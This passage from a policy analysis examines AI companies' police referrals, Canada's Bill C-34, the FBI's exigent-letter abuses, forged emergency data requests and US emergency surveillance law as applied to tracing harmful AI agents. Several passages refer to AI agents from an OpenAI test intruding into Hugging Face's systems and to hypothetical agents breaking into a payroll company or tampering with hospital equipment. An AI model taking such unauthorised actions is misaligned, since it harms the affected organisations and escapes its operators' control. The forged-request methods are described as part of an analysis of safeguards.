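Outsiders have had trouble checking these changes. OpenAI did not tell Global News when it had changed the criteria. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also review old flagged cases and refer any that met the new standard. The company did not confirm this when BetaKit asked for its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April, Solomon said Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety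 institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police. The province's independent privacy commissioner had meanwhile ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. On 30 October, more than eight months after the shooting, The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a court to review that order. The commissioner and the company were still arguing about which documents the commissioner could see.

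On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, many times the rate at which police sent it emergency requests in the first half of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that there was no earlier figure for comparison. The number could reflect the looser criteria, more users, or better detection. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

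In a Florida case, a referral from OpenAI led to an arrest. In the spring of 2026 a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case, an automatic system flagged his chats and passed them to human reviewers, and OpenAI then reported him to law enforcement. The FBI sent the records to the county sheriff about six days before deputies arrested him on 29 May. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

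The sheriff's office visited the woman, who had saved many of the man's messages to her, and detectives compared them with what he had told ChatGPT. The file from the FBI contained two months of his side of the ChatGPT conversation, including his feelings about the breakup. The sheriff would have had no reason to act on a name without the threats.

Anthropic has made referrals too. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. He criticises Anthropic for not publishing the threshold it applied in either case.

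### Canada's bill requires disclosure of the policy

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots. Section 51 of the bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

The bill does not oblige the company to tell the police. Section 58 requires each operator to give a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for deciding when to notify the police that someone may be about to kill or seriously injure another person. A company that had no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The operator must also report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, but the public version of the plan must leave out the circumstances.

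DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) interprets this as a deliberate choice of transparency over a duty to report. The regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue on companies that break the rules, and the most serious offences could bring criminal fines of up to C$20 million or 5 per cent, whichever is greater in each case. If the bill passes, Canada's regulator will receive more information about referrals than the US Congress gets about emergency disclosures, because the figures will come from the companies and cover every police force they notify.

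British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she called for changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences together with the bill would be adequate. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that by 5 December a parliamentary committee had nearly finished its hearings and was due to consider amendments in the new year.

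### Should companies have to report?

Giansante argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and health professionals must speak up when they believe a patient is a serious threat. An AI company chooses its own threshold for reporting and faces no legal penalty for setting it too high. She thinks companies will keep reporting too little until this changes. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called it unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report.

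The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because a doctor knows the patient and can ask questions, while an AI company sees text from an account and may not be able to tell a plan from a short story. The comparison with banks is closer, but it has a drawback, since banks can report suspicious customers because the law makes them identify and monitor all their customers.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in an Epoch Times article against even the bill's milder rules. He says that a company cannot find dangerous conversations without scanning lawful ones, and that the threat of large fines will push it to send false alarms to the police. Officers would then read private conversations that they would otherwise have needed a judge's approval to see. People who expect this may stop asking chatbots about crime, extremism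 or their own mental health.

False alarms are hard to avoid, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning to kill someone. If an automatic monitor catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, it will flag 900 planners and about 50,000 innocent people. Human reviewers could clear most of the innocent people, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that already cannot keep up.

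Neilson's objection to scanning is weaker against a narrow duty to report. A law could require a report only when a human reviewer has found a serious threat, which would add no monitoring. OpenAI already scans chats, and its staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account before deciding not to call the police. However, such a law might tempt companies to review fewer chats, since they would not have to report what they had not read.

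US law already requires providers to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it. OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Reporting on that scale is possible partly because the material is usually illegal regardless of who has it or why. A violent sentence typed into a chatbot is harder to judge because it may be a threat, a scene from a novel or a bad joke.

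The outcome therefore depends mostly on the threshold for reporting. If a law had copied OpenAI's old standard of credible and imminent planning, OpenAI could have made the same decision in June 2025, though a court might later have found that decision wrong. Bill C-34 describes the notifications that companies must count in much broader terms: "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious harm. A duty to report on those grounds would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge account and the accounts of a great many people who would never hurt anyone.

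With AI agents, a company could judge actions as well as words. A command that shuts down a hospital's pumps is harder to dismiss as harmless than a violent paragraph. But the people reading the logs can still misjudge them, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026 when they let the test that caused the suspicious network scanning continue.

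## How emergency disclosure was abused

An employee who handles an emergency request usually knows only what the person asking has told them. Between 2003 and 2006, FBI agents obtained telephone records by claiming emergencies that often did not exist. Checking their identity would not have stopped them, because they were real agents. Since 2021, criminals have obtained customers' data by pretending to be police officers with an emergency. Their stories might have justified disclosure if a real officer had told them, so asking for a better reason would not have prevented the fraud.

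### The FBI's exigent letters

In a terrorism or espionage investigation, the FBI can demand telephone records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter. A senior official must certify that the records are relevant to an open investigation, and in the early 2000s each letter normally went through four levels of approval. A telephone company could also volunteer records in an emergency under the exception in section 2702.

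After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the FBI wanted to get telephone records faster. One telephone company placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office, where he could search the company's database. The company's name is classified, so the Justice Department's internal watchdog calls it Company A in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). Agents at first gave the analyst grand jury subpoenas, which they could get quickly because prosecutors worked in the same offices. After the prosecutors moved out, the agents began giving him "exigent letters" and sending the subpoenas later. Some of the New York staff then helped set up a Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters, and the practice moved there with them.

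*Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) reports that one FBI unit issued at least 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. In most of them, the FBI claimed that it needed the records "due to exigent circumstances" and had already submitted subpoenas for them to a prosecutor's office. In most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena, and many of the letters did not concern an emergency.

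The unit handled some real emergencies, including bomb threats, kidnappings and some of the most serious terrorist threats of those years. But its staff came to use "exigent" for almost anything urgent. When investigators asked Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, whether he meant by this a threat of death or injury, he said no and spoke of "rapidly moving events". Agents used the letters to look for fugitives and for the sources of press leaks. In one operation they sought records on hundreds of numbers associated with a terrorist who was already dead, and the supervisors in charge told investigators that this had not been an emergency.

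Some requests were not connected to an open investigation. One agent was not concerned because he expected somebody to open a case eventually. Many requests were also far too broad. Only 77 of the 722 letters gave a range of dates, so the companies often handed over records for much longer periods than a national security letter would have covered.

### Why the phone companies complied

By late 2004 three telephone companies had employees in the unit's open-plan office, at desks next to the unit chief's room. They had FBI email accounts and attended the unit's meetings and happy hours. One of Company A's analysts kept an email folder called "TEAM USA".

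The agents and the company employees each assumed that the other side had checked the letters. The employees trusted the FBI, and one told investigators that "it wasn't my place to police the police". Rogers first heard about the letters from a Company A analyst, who told him that lawyers for the company and the government had approved them for use in New York. Rogers did not find out who these lawyers were. Another agent signed 139 letters although he knew that the claim about subpoenas was untrue. He thought the form came from the phone companies and that their lawyers had approved it.

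Company B's employee was more careful. On his second day he turned down an exigent letter and asked for a national security letter instead, which left the FBI analyst "stunned". His supervisor told him to accept exigent letters but to make sure the proper paperwork followed. He later said he learned the details of a case less than a quarter of the time. In October 2006 Company B began stamping each letter with the wording of the emergency exception, and he released records only after the requester initialled and dated the stamp. The use of exigent letters was nearly over by then, and he stamped only 13.

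Company employees often prepared the exigent letters themselves and gave them to agents to sign, sometimes after handing over the records. One had an icon on his computer desktop that produced the form. Fine found that agents had also requested records on at least 3,500 phone numbers without any letter, by email, by telephone, in person or on post-it notes. Agents also asked for "sneak peeks", in which a company employee looked up a number and described what was there or let the agent read it on the screen. A senior FBI official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Company C's employee estimated that he had given about 300 sneak peeks, nearly half of the unit's requests to him.

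A sneak peek would be especially revealing with identity records, because a one-word answer can disclose the identity. If a detective asks an AI company whether a certain agent belongs to Mara, the hospital's purchasing clerk, he learns as much from a "yes" as he would from being given her name. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2008 that section 2702 bars a provider from even confirming that it serves a particular person, unless an exception applies.

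### The reporters' records

In one leak investigation, an FBI agent asked whether the phone companies could retrieve the call records of reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* for a seven-month period. He wanted to know only whether it was possible, because federal rules required the Attorney General's approval before anyone could subpoena reporters' records. A supervisor in the analysis unit sent Company A an exigent letter anyway, without specifying dates. Company A handed over records of 1,627 calls, three of which fell within the seven months.

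The unit loaded all the records into a database, where they stayed for more than three years. An analyst emailed them to the agent, who did not open the attachments or realise what he had received. The Inspector General's staff discovered the records in 2008. The FBI then deleted them and informed the reporters, who could not have complained earlier because nobody had told them. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, phoned the editors of both newspapers to express regret.

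### Paperwork after the fact

The companies kept asking for the subpoenas that the letters had promised. By November 2004 the unit owed paperwork for hundreds of telephone numbers. The FBI offices that had wanted the records already had them, so they had little reason to go back and justify the request, and some had since closed the case. In an FBI training video from that year, a supervisor who has already obtained some records asks a field agent for a national security letter "to cover the books".

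FBI lawyers learned of the exigent letters in late 2004. They allowed the letters to continue in situations they believed were emergencies, and they helped issue national security letters for records the FBI already had. None of the lawyers read an exigent letter until May 2006. The lawyer who read it corrected the reference to subpoenas and sent the unit a new version to use.

Between May and October 2006, FBI officials tried to clear the backlog with 11 "blanket" national security letters, one of which listed 700 phone numbers. The law does not allow retroactive letters, and some of the numbers had nothing to do with national security. The FBI did not disclose in any of the 11 letters that it already had the records, some for more than three years.

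The inaccurate paperwork also reached the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance in national security cases. Investigators checked 37 applications to the court and found five misstatements in four sworn declarations. In one, according to the 2010 review, an FBI supervisor swore that a national security letter had confirmed who held a telephone number. In fact an agent had just asked the phone company, and the FBI served the letter two weeks after the application. In another case the letter was dated more than two months after the court's order.

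The Justice Department corrected the record in 2008 but told the court the errors were not material. The information about the subscribers was accurate, and the statute does not exclude evidence that the government obtained by violating it. The Inspector General agreed the errors were immaterial under the court's rules, though he considered any inaccurate statement to the court serious. The judges had no independent record to check the declarations against. A judge reviewing the opening of an AI agent's identity record would be just as easy to mislead if the only account of the request came from the officer who made it.

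### Why it lasted and what exposed it

The FBI did not keep copies of the letters or a reliable list of its requests. The unit had started a tracking database, but a new chief dropped it in February 2005 after staff complained it was cumbersome. After that, the unit relied on lists kept by phone company employees to find out what it had requested. Three supervisors told investigators they had raised concerns with Rogers and that he had directed them to carry on. Rogers did not recall this. According to the same review, nobody in the unit took such concerns to more senior managers.

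People outside the FBI had even less chance of noticing the abuse. The FBI had to report its national security letters to Congress, but neither those reports nor the annual reports on emergency disclosures included exigent letters.

Congress exposed the FBI's use of exigent letters more or less by accident. In March 2006 it ordered the Inspector General to review national security letters, and on 17 May an FBI lawyer mentioned exigent letters in an interview with the Inspector General's staff. The number of new exigent letters was already falling, and it dropped sharply once the FBI knew about the review. The FBI banned the practice in March 2007, when the Inspector General published his first report. By then, FBI lawyers had known about the practice for more than two years.

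The Office of the Inspector General could investigate without relying on the FBI's files. It interviewed more than 100 current and former FBI employees and subpoenaed the three phone companies, which still had copies of the letters. Even so, its count of the letters is probably too low, since one agent estimated that he had signed 50 to 60 and investigators found only 19 of them.

### The FBI's reply and reforms

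The FBI argued afterwards that many of the requests could have qualified as emergency disclosures under section 2702. The Inspector General accepted that some might have, but the officials who ran the practice said they had not been relying on that exception. He also doubted that the phone companies' employees had known enough to believe in good faith that there was an emergency, as the statute requires. The FBI answered that an employee could hold that belief without knowing the facts.

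It took the same view in its new guidance of March 2007, telling agents that a company's belief could rest entirely on a statement from the FBI. If that is correct, a company employee needs to check little more than whether the request comes from the FBI and declares an emergency.

The guidance was stricter about the FBI's own procedures. A senior official now had to approve each emergency request, and the file had to record the approval and the nature of the emergency. Agents could still make the request by telephone. The FBI trained its staff in the rules. By January 2008, the phone companies' employees had moved out of the FBI's offices. FBI officials said the companies could still respond quickly in an emergency, which suggests that sharing an office had not been essential for speed.

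The FBI then reviewed the records it had obtained on 4,379 telephone numbers. It kept the records on about three-quarters of the numbers, in many cases by issuing a new national security letter from an investigation that was still open. It decided to delete the records on 739 numbers and could not find records for the rest. A genuine emergency was the reason for keeping records on only 147 numbers, though staff considered whether there had been one only when they had no other basis for keeping the records.

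Prosecutors declined to charge anyone. Fine recommended that the FBI consider disciplining those involved, and in April 2010 it was still considering it. He judged the reforms reasonable, but the new approvals and explanations stay in the FBI's own files, so outsiders see them only if they seek them out.

Fine also worried about the FBI's argument, first made in response to a draft of his report, that phone companies could volunteer certain call records even without an emergency. The Justice Department's lawyers agreed with the FBI in January 2010. Most of the details are classified. The FBI said it did not currently intend to use the full extent of this power, but Fine pointed out that it lacked the oversight Congress had attached to national security letters.

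### Forged emergency requests

Criminals have abused emergency disclosure by posing as police. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that hackers had deceived Apple and Meta this way in mid-2021 and obtained customers' addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. A month later it reported that criminals had used data from fake emergency requests to harass and sexually extort people, including children.

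Some forgers send their requests from hacked police email accounts, so a recipient who checks the address will find that it belongs to the police. Others use an address that only looks official. In December 2025 WIRED described a request to Charter Communications, an American cable company, that seemed to come from the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida. An employee replied within minutes with a customer's name, home address, telephone numbers and email address. The sender belonged to a group that sells personal information, and he said the group had also deceived other large technology companies.

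Charter's employee did what a victim in a real emergency would have wanted. Brian Krebs, a security journalist, pointed out in 2022 that a company that receives an emergency request risks either giving a customer's data to a criminal or leaving someone to die. Section 2702 gives the company little reason to be more careful, because it excuses honest mistakes.

The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, with no shared directory or standard email domain. Their addresses may end in .gov, .org, .us or .com. An employee of the company that received the request can call the agency to check that it is genuine, as long as the phone number doesn't come from the request itself. This works well with a large city's police force, but a department with four officers may not answer at three in the morning. The request may also have come from abroad.

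In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were sending fraudulent emergency requests from hacked US and foreign government accounts. It advised them to look for doctored signatures and logos and to check that the laws cited made sense for the agency. These checks catch careless forgeries but are much less useful against someone who has taken over a real officer's account and filled in the form correctly.

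### Verification portals

Kodex, a company founded by a former FBI agent, runs online portals through which police send requests to technology companies. Officers register, and Kodex verifies them before they can use the portal, so most of the checking takes place before there is an emergency. Kodex can also spot unusual account activity across several companies, which one company alone might miss. Krebs reported in November 2024 that Kodex had handled about 1,600 emergency requests in the previous year and that roughly 30 per cent had failed a second round of checks. Some of these may have been honest officers' mistakes, but the figure suggests that having an account is not enough to show that a request is valid.

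A criminal who controls an officer's email may be able to register in the officer's name or reset the officer's password. A corrupt officer could submit requests in exchange for money. Many companies still accept emergency requests by email because they don't want to turn away an officer who has never registered, so a forger can use email too.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, told Krebs in 2022 that the only real solution would be for the FBI to vouch for the identity of every state and local police officer. He doubted that even this would work, because the FBI would have trouble confirming in real time that a request came from a particular small department. Identity checks also would not stop officers who lie, and every FBI agent who signed an exigent letter would have passed one.

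Forged requests would be a serious danger to any system that stores the identities of AI agents' principals. Suppose a woman has moved to get away from a violent former partner, and he recognises her agent's identifier on a website where it is selling her old furniture. If he can pass for a police officer long enough to persuade the record holder to unseal her identity record, he can get her new address.

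### How much delay the safeguards add

Neither the FBI nor the technology companies have published figures on how long these checks take, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Added delay | Against false claims by real officers | Against impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record holder's system logs each lookup and copies the log to an outside reviewer | Seconds | Strong, if the reviewer reads it | Helps to find them afterwards |
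| The requester signs a statement describing the emergency | A few minutes | Moderate | Weak |
| A senior officer approves the request | Minutes to an hour | Moderate | Weak, unless the company contacts that officer |
| The company calls the agency back | Minutes, or hours for a small agency at night | Weak | Strong |
| The officer uses a verified portal account | Almost none after registration | Weak | Strong, unless someone has stolen the account |
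| The company notifies the customer afterwards | None | Moderate | Helps to find them afterwards |

The log would have made the most difference at the FBI. The record holder's computer should create it, not the officer, and the system should display a name only after someone has entered a reason. Such a log would also have recorded the sneak peeks, which left almost no trace. The Communications Analysis Unit sent about 16 exigent letters a month, few enough for an outside reviewer to read every one. The reviewer would then have asked for the promised subpoenas and learned within weeks that most did not exist.

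AI companies receive few enough emergency requests to check each one thoroughly. OpenAI gets about one a week, so its staff could telephone the requesting agency every time. That would become harder if harmful agents made such requests common. A company with thousands a year would probably need a portal for most of them and telephone calls for officers who had not registered with it.

An hour's delay for a callback would have made little difference to the nine-day search after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it could matter a great deal if an agent were changing the settings on hospital ventilators. The AI company can suspend the agent as soon as a plausible request arrives, and release the principal's name only once a callback has confirmed who is asking. A forger could exploit this too, by getting a rival's agent suspended or stopping a hospital's insulin orders. The company could restart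 the agent within the hour if the callback exposed the fraud, whereas it could not take back an address it had already given to a stalker.

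## US emergency orders that a judge reviews afterwards

FBI agents who signed exigent letters promised that subpoenas would follow, and for years they faced no consequences when none did. Three American statutes, by contrast, let officials start emergency surveillance on their own authority but set a deadline for taking the case to a judge.

| | Wiretap, 18 U.S.C. § 2518(7) | Tracing, 18 U.S.C. § 3125 | Foreign intelligence, 50 U.S.C. § 1805(e) |
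|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Immediate danger of death or serious injury, or a conspiracy that threatens national security or is typical of organised crime | Immediate danger of death or serious injury, an organised-crime conspiracy, an immediate threat to national security, or an ongoing attack on a protected computer | An urgent need for foreign intelligence before a judge can act |
| Who may start it | An officer designated by one of the top three Justice Department officials or by a chief state or local prosecutor | The same, but more Justice Department officials may designate officers | The Attorney General |
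| Deadline | Apply within 48 hours | Obtain the order within 48 hours | Tell a judge at once and apply within seven days |
| Data if no order follows | Counts as illegally obtained | No rule | Almost complete ban on use |
| Notice if no order follows | To the person named in the application | No rule | To Americans named in the application, unless the court waives it |

All three statutes cover communications as they happen, so none of them gives access to stored identity records. A trace can still lead from a harmful agent to the company that knows who the agent's principal is.

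### Emergency wiretaps

A wiretap captures what people say or write. Before approving one, a judge must normally find probable cause to believe that someone is committing a crime from a fixed list, and that ordinary methods of investigation have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* (Section 2518) lets a designated officer start without an order if there is no time to get one and the officer reasonably concludes that a judge would have grounds to issue it. An emergency wiretap therefore requires evidence as strong as any other wiretap does. States cannot relax these rules because, as the Office of Justice Programs explains, federal law overrides any state law that allows wiretapping with less justification.

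The emergency power covered only conspiracies for its first 16 years, until Congress added danger of death or serious injury in 1984.

The officer has 48 hours from the first interception to apply to a judge. Until then the wiretap may run, but it must stop as soon as the officer has the communication he was looking for or the judge refuses. After a refusal, the law treats everything intercepted as illegally obtained. Within 90 days of the application, the judge must also have a notice served on the person named in the application, giving the dates and stating whether the police intercepted anything. The government can ask the judge, without the target present, to postpone the notice.

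This works less well if the officer never applies. The intercepted material still counts as illegally obtained, but the notice goes to "the person named in the application", and without an application nobody is named. No judge knows that a notice should be sent, either.

The statute also protects an AI agent's traffic less than it protects a telephone call. Section 2518 lets a defendant ask a court to exclude an illegally intercepted call from evidence. In 1986, Congress denied that remedy for electronic communications, which include email and nearly everything an agent sends, so the defendant must instead show that the interception violated the Constitution.

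Encryption limits what a wiretap on an agent would reveal. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 525 wiretaps in which officials encountered encryption, and in 486 of those they could not read the messages.

### Emergency tracing of numbers and addresses

A pen register records the numbers or network addresses that a phone or computer contacts, and a trap and trace device records where incoming communications come from. Neither may record the contents of communications, but the addresses often remain visible even when the messages are encrypted. The law covers computer networks as well as telephones, according to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual.

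Police normally need a court order before tracing, though it is much easier to get than a wiretap order. Under section 3123 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of an Order For a Pen Register* (2023), the court "shall" issue the order once a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation.

Section 3125 lets a designated officer start tracing before a judge reviews the decision. The most important trigger for AI agents is the fourth, "an ongoing attack on a protected computer" that amounts to a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Congress added it in November 2002, and it was still in the statute on 2 July 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Emergency pen register and trap and trace device installation*. Under federal computer-crime law, almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer.

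An AI intrusion can therefore justify emergency tracing even when nobody's life is in danger. This trigger would probably have applied if Hugging Face had reported its intruder on 12 July 2026, while the agents were still at work. A trace on the outside machine the agents used as a base would have recorded the addresses connecting to it, and one of them might have pointed to OpenAI. By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, its last recovered sign of the agents was almost three days old, and an officer would have had trouble calling the attack ongoing.

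The fourth trigger also requires the attack to be a crime, which is less obvious when an agent acts on its own. Computer-crime law punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. This probably would not have stopped the trace, because the officer only has to make a reasonable judgement from the facts available, and an intrusion looks like a crime until investigators learn otherwise. But if the police already knew that a company's test had gone wrong by accident, the trigger might not apply, even though the agents were doing just as much damage.

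The 48-hour deadline is stricter for tracing than for wiretaps, because the judge must issue the order by then or the tracing must stop. An officer who knowingly traces someone without applying for an order within 48 hours violates the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2011), which sets a penalty of up to a year in prison for illegal tracing.

But section 3125 does not require the police to delete what they collected if the judge refuses, or to tell the person they traced. Congress was stricter with emergency tracing for foreign intelligence. If no order follows that kind of tracing, officials generally cannot use the information in legal proceedings or disclose it, according to a summary of that part of the U.S. Code.

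### Emergency foreign intelligence surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, covers spying on foreign governments, terrorist groups and their agents inside the United States. Investigators would naturally use it if they suspected that a foreign state was running the AI agents behind an attack. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally approves each target in advance. The government has to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision, so starting surveillance before approval can save a week or more.

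Under section 1805(e), in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the Attorney General must reasonably determine that the surveillance cannot wait for an order and that the facts would support one, which means probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The section does not require that anyone be in danger. FISA's definition of "Attorney General" includes the deputy and the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, but both are still far more senior than a police officer.

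The Attorney General must tell a judge of the court as soon as the decision is made, and must apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days. Rules that limit what officials may keep and share about Americans apply from the start.

Without an order, the surveillance must end after seven days, or earlier if the judge refuses or the officials have what they wanted. If no order is issued, they may not use the information before any court, grand jury, agency or congressional committee. Federal officers also may not otherwise use or share information about a "United States person" (a citizen, a permanent resident, or certain companies and associations) without that person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

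Section 1806(j) of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2021) requires the judge to notify any United States person named in the failed application, but foreigners have no right to notice. The government can get the notice postponed for 90 days and then cancelled if it shows good cause.

### What the judge and the company have to do

None of the three statutes expressly requires the judge to find that there was an emergency. For a wiretap, the judge reviews the evidence of a crime and the need for the wiretap. For foreign intelligence, the judge reviews the evidence about the target. A judge can still ask why the officer did not wait, and a defendant may raise the question later.

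The gap is widest for tracing. Under Section 3125, the judge applies the ordinary standard, which requires only a government lawyer's certificate of relevance. An officer who exaggerated the attack could still get the order, because the addresses would be relevant to the investigation either way.

The statutes also give less power over companies than the phrase "emergency order" implies. They expressly require a telephone company or cloud host to help only once a judge has issued an order. Before that, section 3125 provides only for paying the company's reasonable expenses, and FISA protects it from lawsuits if it helps on an emergency request. A company that wants to see a court order first may be able to delay a trace for hours. Most companies will probably help, but in the first hours their position is closer to emergency disclosure than to compulsion.

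### A break-in at a payroll company, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payroll company in Ohio and starts copying the bank details of 40,000 workers. The agent runs on a server rented from a hosting company. The times below are invented, except for the 48-hour limit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 22:00 | The payroll company notices the intruder and calls the FBI |
| Friday, 23:30 | A designated FBI agent confirms that the copying is continuing and that it looks like a serious crime |
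| Saturday, 01:00 | The hosting company agrees to help, tracing starts, and the 48 hours begin |
| Saturday, 02:00 | The trace shows the server contacting an AI company's model, and someone controlling the server from a home internet connection in Oregon |
| Saturday, 09:00 | The payroll company locks the agent out |
| Sunday, 15:00 | A prosecutor applies to the judge on duty |
| Sunday, 17:00 | The judge signs the order, eight hours before the deadline |
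| Tuesday, 11:00 | The internet provider answers a subpoena with the Oregon customer's name |

The emergency exception in section 2702 did not apply, because the theft put nobody in physical danger. Under section 3125, the FBI got an IP address within four hours of the call, but getting the customer's name took more than three days, because that section does not cover subscriber data. The Oregon customer may also be a victim whose home router the real operator hijacked.

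If the intruder had finished copying and left by 21:00, the FBI could not have used the attack as its trigger. But once tracing has begun, it does not automatically have to stop when the attack ends. It must stop when the officer has "the information sought". The FBI might say that at 02:00 it had only part of that information and wanted to see whether the operator moved on to another victim. A stricter reading of the phrase would have required the FBI to stop once it had the Oregon address.

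The judge's review came 40 hours after the tracing began and did not slow it down. If the judge had refused, the tracing would have ended on Sunday. The FBI could still have kept the Oregon address, and section 3125 would not have required anyone to tell the householder.

### How often officials use these powers

The public does not know how often American officials use emergency wiretaps or emergency tracing in criminal cases, or how often a judge refuses to approve them afterwards. The published figures do not separate emergencies from ordinary cases.

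Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that ended in 2025, down from 2,297 the year before, according to the U.S. Courts' news release *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). The full report's summary does not give the number of emergency wiretaps. Federal law requires judges to report each application to the courts' administrative office, including those they deny, but not whether the wiretap began before they saw the application.

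Judges rarely refuse wiretap requests of any kind. In 2015, they denied none of 4,148 requests, The Washington Times (2016) reported. These figures are incomplete, however, and the 2025 report lacks prosecutors' reports for 329 wiretaps. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder relays complaints from prosecutors and judges that the annual report is outdated and incomplete, but notes that no other regular publication covers the subject.

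The figures on tracing are less informative. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Report on the Use of Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* for 2021 counts 24,383 original pen register orders for the department's four law enforcement agencies. It also counts 16,016 pen registers for email or computer networks, up from 6,262 in 2018. Neither year's report gives a number for emergencies or refusals, and Congress did not ask for one. The counts also exclude state police and the Department of Homeland Security.

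For foreign intelligence surveillance, the Attorney General must tell four congressional committees twice a year how many times officials used the emergency power in section 1805(e) and how many later orders approved or denied the surveillance. The U.S. Code's *Report of electronic surveillance* does not require the annual public report to include those numbers. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight* does require a public report on emergency tracing under FISA, including later approvals and denials, as far as national security permits. For the second half of 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported no emergency uses and no ordinary applications.

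The foreign intelligence court's refusal rate depends heavily on how it is counted. The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress in April 2026 that the court had approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, eight of them with changes. The courts' count starts with the government's drafts and includes physical searches. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 as submitted, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so it changed or refused 39 per cent. The wiretap figures may also leave out some applications that judges would have changed or refused, since a prosecutor who expects a refusal can decide not to file.

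### Does later review deter abuse?

The basic argument for after-the-fact review is that an officer who must justify an emergency to a judge within days has a reason not to invent one. The deadline strengthens this argument. Under section 3125, a trace becomes unlawful on the third day if no judge has approved it, so officials cannot build up a backlog like the one behind the exigent letters without breaking the law each time. An application also leaves a record outside the agency, where a judge or an inspector can find it years later.

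Nobody has good data on whether officers behave better as a result, but one audit suggests that some skip the review. Cell-site simulators imitate a phone mast to detect nearby phones. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the Secret Service and the investigations arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used them in urgent cases without always getting the tracing order required within 48 hours. The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says* notes that the number of such cases is undisclosed.

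The reasons were mostly bureaucratic. Techdirt's *DHS Oversight Report Says ICE, Secret Service Illegally Deployed Stingray Devices* (2023) quotes the audit's finding that one county prosecutor's office had decided it "would not file" emergency applications after urgent missions. The Secret Service said federal prosecutors thought orders were unnecessary because the devices did not involve a phone company. The agency's records also did not show that its urgent cases met the tracing law's definition of an emergency. Officers may treat a suspect's likely escape or the destruction of evidence as "exigent" and act without a warrant, but neither counts as an emergency under section 3125. The FBI had also blurred the meaning of "exigent" twenty years earlier.

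A judge cannot notice that an application is missing unless someone has told the court to expect one. FISA addresses this by requiring the Attorney General to tell a judge when the surveillance starts. The two criminal statutes have no such rule, though a short automatic message to the court would take none of the officer's time.

### One side, hindsight and cases without a trial

Even when officials do apply, the judge hears only from them, and the target usually does not know about the surveillance. The FBI's inaccurate statements to the foreign intelligence court show how hard it is for a judge to catch an error alone. Ordinary warrants, which judges review in advance, have the same weakness, so this is a reason to give the judge more information rather than to require advance review in emergencies.

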